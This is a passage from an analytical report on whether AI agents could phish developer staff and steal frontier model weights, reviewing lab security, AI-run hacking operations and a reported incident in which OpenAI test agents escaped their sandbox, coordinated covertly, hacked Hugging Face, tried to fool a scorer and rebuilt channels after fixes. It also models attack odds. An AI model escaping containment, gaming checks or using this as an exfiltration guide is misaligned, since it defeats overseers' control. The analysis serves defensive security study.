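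Like the February report, the August 2026 risk report lists ten main controls. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them, and the public version doesn't identify which. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop the excluded attackers. It can't inspect its rivals' security, so its claim about them is only an informed opinion. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Stricter controls on customers also make stealing the weights more attractive than misusing the service.

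Anthropic also has more to protect now. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has an unreleased model, Model 2, that it doesn't plan to sell. A thief couldn't get access to it by signing up. thezvi thinks its theft would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for still relying on ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. It says developers would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. For automated research, it adds that even malicious employees with the highest level of access shouldn't become much more able to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It plans to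 keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund ambitious security research.

### What could an ordinary account at OpenAI open?

Former OpenAI employees have said that an ordinary account at the company had broad access. Reuters interviewed five people familiar with OpenAI's practices for a November 2026 story, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, including with top executives and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

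Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anybody with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

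OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five people also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

These accounts are compatible, because the employees described how widely OpenAI shared its code and research, while its reply mostly concerns the weights. Nobody outside the company has publicly tested the separation between the two. The Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's private code in July 2026 came closest, but they stopped after proposing one harmless change. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, notes that a single large repository doesn't isolate projects the way separate repositories do, and that security teams need to distinguish what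 an AI agent can read from what it can change.

The code could be useful to a thief even if it contained no weights. It might reveal a model's architecture, which anyone who steals the weights also needs. RAND says many more people need to know the architecture than need the weights. The code might also show which systems handle the weights and who looks after them, which would help the thief choose the next employee to deceive.

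#### The engineer charged over a hidden recorder

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reported that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and his lawyers didn't respond to Reuters.

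The alleged searches show how much an employee's account can reveal about a company's plans when an AI tool can search the company's documents. Nobody in this case is accused of stealing a login or impersonating anyone, and the reported allegations don't mention weights, but someone who had stolen the account could have asked the same questions. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting the tool's searches to what each employee's job requires and by flagging questions unrelated to that job.

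The recorder is also a reminder that an insider can collect plans and research ideas, though not weights, without touching a computer system.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. In August, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November the company announced that outside researchers would join a new security project, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

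A reorganisation on that scale suggests that OpenAI thought its security needed a lot of work. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, says that executives had earlier dismissed two employees' warnings about the security of the company's model tests in order to release the models on time. OpenAI's models later escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. That failure concerned the isolation of tests rather than employees' accounts, so it is only indirect evidence about how well OpenAI guards its weights.

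### Which accounts lead to both secrets and weights?

Developers don't publish lists of who can reach their weights, but the work people do gives a fair idea.

| Account | What it probably exposes | How it could lead to the weights | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff, such as recruiters and finance | Email, plans, colleagues' details | Only by helping the thief deceive someone else | Call-backs for sensitive requests |
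| Product engineers and many researchers | Shared code, research notes, perhaps the use of unreleased models | By requesting access, if the job allows it | Separate repositories; interfaces that don't allow copying |
| Engineers who train, modify or serve models | All of that, and the details of how the models run | With one colleague's approval, for a limited time | The second approver; limits on outgoing data |
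| Administrators of computing clusters and login systems | Credentials, network plans, security settings | By changing who has access, or weakening the controls | Two approvals for any change; hourly logins |

The accounts in the last two rows offer both valuable secrets and a way to reach the weights. Of the two, a compromised administrator account may be more dangerous, because administrators can sometimes change the rules that restrict everyone else. Administrators may also have little to do with AI research, so a company that gives extra protection only to its well-known scientists would miss them.

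Some people with this kind of access may not work for the developer. Cloud companies run much of the hardware, and Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-person code review and protection against insiders.

A developer can also give these engineers and administrators two accounts each. They would use the first for email, chat and shared code. The second would be only for systems that handle weights, and they would use it from a separate machine that can't receive outside messages. An attacker who deceived an engineer by email would then get the first account, which can't request the weights.

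## Could a weaker AI agent carry out the whole operation?

There is no public case of an AI agent deceiving an employee, using the stolen login and copying a frontier model's weights without people directing it. Agents have done several of these steps separately, some within hours, and often using models weaker than the best available. A weaker agent would probably have the most trouble getting from one employee's account to the weights before anyone reacted, and better-written messages don't help much with that.

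### How weak is a weaker agent?

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are some months behind the leading developers' newest models. An agent built on one would be weaker than its target's models but well ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 models whose emails got as many clicks as those written by human experts. Poor writing is therefore unlikely to stop it. A lag of a few months can matter more for technical work. In the attack on OpenAI's forum, the previous Claude model failed to write the code and the newest one succeeded.

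Open-weight models are useful for serious security work too. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work, so the company used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Analysing an attack is different from carrying one out, but it requires much of the same knowledge.

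The best evidence about weaker agents is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The weaker models were evidently good enough for spies and criminals to use, though people directed all of these operations.

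An agent might also use a better model. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the customers paid for the work and the requests seemed to come from them. Companies can limit this by capping spending on each key and cancelling exposed keys quickly. The developer can also see the requests and cut them off, which it can't do when an open-weight model runs on somebody else's machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected Chinese attackers who put open-weight models inside breached cloud accounts, which kept their instructions away from commercial monitoring.

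### What people still did in AI-run operations

| Operation | What the AI did | What people did | Did it deceive employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, September 2025 | 80–90% of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations | Chose targets and approved the major steps | None described |
| Russian espionage, reported September 2026 | Set up phishing sites, sent emails, watched for victims, rebuilt malware | Chose targets, directed intrusions, refined the instructions | Yes |
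| Attacks on about 30 AI companies, reported September 2026 | Looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them | Chose the targets and the goal | None described; the attacker deceived an AI system |
| Mass credential theft, spring 2026 | Scanned systems, collected credentials, fixed errors | Broke in first and supplied the instructions | None described |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Planned and carried out the attack | Set a hacking test with safeguards reduced | None known |

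The 80–90% figure in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) measures how much of the labour Claude did, not how many of the decisions it made. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. People also decided whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. An agent working alone could easily approve its own plans, but no person would be checking for mistakes. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery. Only a handful of the roughly 30 targets had confirmed break-ins.

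The Russian group came closest to automating the phishing of professionals. Its AI workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up the sites, sent the emails and monitored for successful break-ins, while the operators mostly adjusted the instructions. The group took mail from at least eight organisations. It gained access mainly by misusing the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. A hardware key doesn't reliably prevent this, because the employee may use it on the genuine site. However, a company can switch off the kind of sign-in the group exploited.

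In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal tried to access an unreleased Claude model. The attacker had fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which exposed the API keys it held. A follow-on campaign used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed. The attacker wanted access, which is normally easier to get than a copy of the model's weights. Companies can reduce the damage from such attacks by keeping important keys out of any AI system that reads material from strangers.

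Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September 2026, describes the credential theft in the table. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours, but only after a person had broken into a company's cloud systems and given them written instructions. Press accounts differ on what Google said it had not seen. SiliconANGLE says Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider says Google had seen no pipeline that found and exploited unknown software flaws from start to finish. That narrower statement would not rule out an autonomous phishing campaign.

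Thieves have already stolen AI models from companies with weaker security. In one quarter, Google's investigators handled several extortion cases in which thieves had taken businesses' own models, code and prompts. The victims included healthcare and media companies, but SiliconANGLE doesn't identify any victim as a frontier developer.

People mostly contributed organisation and judgement in these operations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse over a one-year period, and concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Freely available software can do some of that organising, and it helps a lone AI agent as much as a lone criminal.

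### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through flaws in a service that supplied software to their test machines. They then broke into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in the company's software and using login credentials they had found exposed on the public internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel they improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

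No agent is known to have tricked anyone into giving it a login. The agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI told METR that it had seen no attempt succeed, and some agents were turned away as bots. A few got permission to see restricted datasets, though it is unclear whether a person granted it or what the requests said. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to private Hugging Face code under a false, harmless-sounding description. Nobody accepted the change, but proposing it triggered an automated process that ran the agent's code. A company can prevent this by requiring a person's approval before such a process runs.

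This is the strongest evidence that agents can carry out a long attack that nobody ordered, but the agents involved weren't weak. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. They also started inside OpenAI, on computers it paid for.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. In its account of that break-in, OpenAI describes control over computing clusters and access to credentials but doesn't mention model weights. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

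### Where a lone agent might get stuck

Keeping up a false identity may take weeks, as it did for the people who deceived the Axios maintainer. An agent would need a record of what it had told each person, which ordinary software can store. A Chinese-speaking group described in Anthropic's 2026 report saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so its agents could resume their work. At OpenAI, an agent passed its notes to a newer one with a larger budget, which took over the research.

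Poor judgement is a bigger problem than poor memory. Within hours, OpenAI's agents worked out how to produce the answers to their test, but they then spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. METR believes they could simply have submitted the answers. An agent equally mistaken about who approves access at a company could spend weeks cultivating the wrong person, with nobody to correct it.

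Creating a fake person is easier than getting real people to respond. Anthropic found a commercial propaganda operation with about 70 invented news sites and more than 250 fake accounts posting comments, yet most of the articles attracted little visible interest. A personal message to one engineer might be more likely to get a response, but the engineer could also check the sender's claimed name and employer.

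Agents may not need much money. In April, an attacker with an exposed access token rented powerful processors at the victim's expense. An attacker can also use stolen API keys to run the language model. It is harder to judge whether an agent could open accounts on outside services. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model had software that opened verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces with help from paid services, but OpenAI's much more capable agents apparently couldn't open a Hugging Face account. Getting a phone number is a similar obstacle, since many services require one to open an account. People sell both phone numbers and verified accounts, so a developer should not treat either as evidence of a caller's identity.

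Speed is the agents' clearest strength once they have access. In an operation by criminals linked to ShinyHunters, one stolen developer token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another of these criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours. A security team that responds the next morning may be too late to protect ordinary accounts, so its systems need to suspend suspicious sessions automatically. But agents must still wait when an action requires a second person's approval, and copying out a terabyte at 100 megabits per second still takes 22 hours.

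It is less clear how well agents can stay hidden. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Companies therefore can't rely on recognising known files and also have to watch for unusual behaviour. OpenAI's agents were much easier to notice. A monitoring tool flagged them on 27 June for scanning the network, and a week later they overloaded a service so badly that it failed. Even so, OpenAI did not connect them to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. In the cases METR saw, the agents that aimed to falsify their records were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. The incident therefore shows little about how long an agent could stay hidden if it tried.

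### A model of the odds

Multiplying the chances of each step shows which ones matter most. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain events and lets analysts update the estimates as evidence arrives. The model here is a much cruder version with invented numbers:

- 30% of recipients click.
- 10% of recipients report the message.
- One click in 100 gives the agent usable access.
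- One such access in 100 leads to the weights.

If recipients act independently, then for *n* messages:

chance of at least one click = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

chance that nobody reports = 0.9ⁿ

Five messages have an 83% chance of getting a click and a 59% chance of going unreported. With 20 messages, a click is almost certain (99.9%), but the chance that nobody reports drops to 12%. The chances of getting further with 20 messages are:

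usable access = 1 − (1 − 0.30 × 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 5.8%

weights = 1 − (1 − 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 0.06%

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Usable access | Weights | Nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 messages) | 5.8% | 0.06% | 12% |
| 10% of recipients click | 2.0% | 0.02% | 12% |
| Everyone clicks | 18% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1 click in 10 gives access | 46% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 1 click in 1,000 gives access | 0.6% | 0.006% | 12% |
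| 1 access in 10 leads to the weights | 5.8% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 1 access in 1,000 leads to the weights | 5.8% | 0.006% | 12% |
| 200 messages | 45% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 2% of recipients report | 5.8% | 0.06% | 67% |
| 30% of recipients report | 5.8% | 0.06% | 0.08% |

Even a message that every recipient clicked on would only slightly more than triple the agent's chances. The share of clicks that give access and the chance of getting from that access to the weights could change far more, and nobody has published either number for an AI developer. If both were ten times higher, an agent sending 20 messages would reach the weights 5.8% of the time, and if both were ten times lower, about 0.0006% of the time. Hardware keys reduce the first number, while second approvals and limits on outgoing data reduce the other.

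Reporting has no effect on success in the table, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the agent sends one message at a time and the first report ends the campaign. If no recipient both gives access and reports, the agent's chance of getting access before a report can't exceed:

0.003 / (0.003 + 0.10) ≈ 2.9%

If 10% of recipients report the messages, the agent's chance of success is 0.3% with one message and about 2.6% with 20, and it can't exceed 2.9% however many the agent sends. If only 2% reported, the limit would be 13%. Raising the reporting rate from 2% to 10% could therefore cut a persistent agent's chance of success by more than three-quarters, provided the security team acts at once. An agent that sends all its messages together can partly avoid this limit, because some people may click before anyone reports.

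### Why the attempts aren't independent

The calculation treats every click as a new roll of the dice, but one company's employees share the same login system. Suppose the chance of one in 100 really means that one developer in 100 has a gap that makes any click enough for access, and the other 99 have none. Twenty messages to a single developer then succeed about 1% of the time instead of 5.8%. The difference grows with the number of messages:

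| Messages to one developer | Each click has its own 1% chance | One shared gap, present 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% |

If gaps are shared like this, an agent does better by trying more companies than by writing to more employees at one company. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies did roughly that. If each of 30 companies has an independent 1% chance of a gap, there is a 26% chance that at least one has a gap. But only a handful of companies have frontier models, and with five companies the chance falls to 5%.

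A later attempt could be more or less likely to work than the first, depending on whether the company or the agent learns faster. If an employee reports a message, the company can block the sender and warn everyone else, which makes the next message less likely to work. The agent can learn too. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials and working methods, and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face once one of them had found a way to read its files.

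### Many patient copies against a warned defender

The attacker's main advantage is that it can keep trying and needs only one success. If 1,000 copies of an agent each sent 20 messages, and every attempt were independent, there would be a 45% chance under the model that at least one copy reached the weights. Copies can also take risks that most human criminals wouldn't. For example, some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments whose results would help the other agents, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own tasks.

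Trying over a longer period helps an agent even if gaps are shared, because companies can open new gaps when they hire staff, install software or make exceptions. If a developer had a 1% chance of a new gap each month, an agent that tried every month would have a 21% chance of finding one within two years. If one access in 100 led to the weights, its chance of reaching them in that time would still be only about 0.2%.

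Fixing one flaw may not be enough to stop AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had fixed the flaw its agents were using and cleared their messages by 6 July. Two days later, the agents had rebuilt their message board using a different method.

The same 20,000 messages would also give the defender about 2,000 reports. The 45% figure holds only if the company learns nothing from any of them, which is hard to believe of a developer that expects to be attacked. An agent can stay quiet by sending very few messages, but then its odds are again around 0.06%.

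Copies also tend to fail together because they rely on the same credentials and machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped at once, probably because something external had ended their runs. All eleven main coordinators METR had identified had stopped by early that day, and the attack faded. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. A cloud company could do similar damage by closing an escaped agent's account.

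Defenders seem more likely to stop a weaker agent working from outside. OpenAI's agents found a new route in two days partly because there were tens of thousands of them, they ran on a powerful model, and they were already inside the company's research systems. An outside agent would have fewer copies and much less to explore. Its best chance would be against a developer that gets a warning and carries on anyway, as OpenAI did after the alert on 27 June, when on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.
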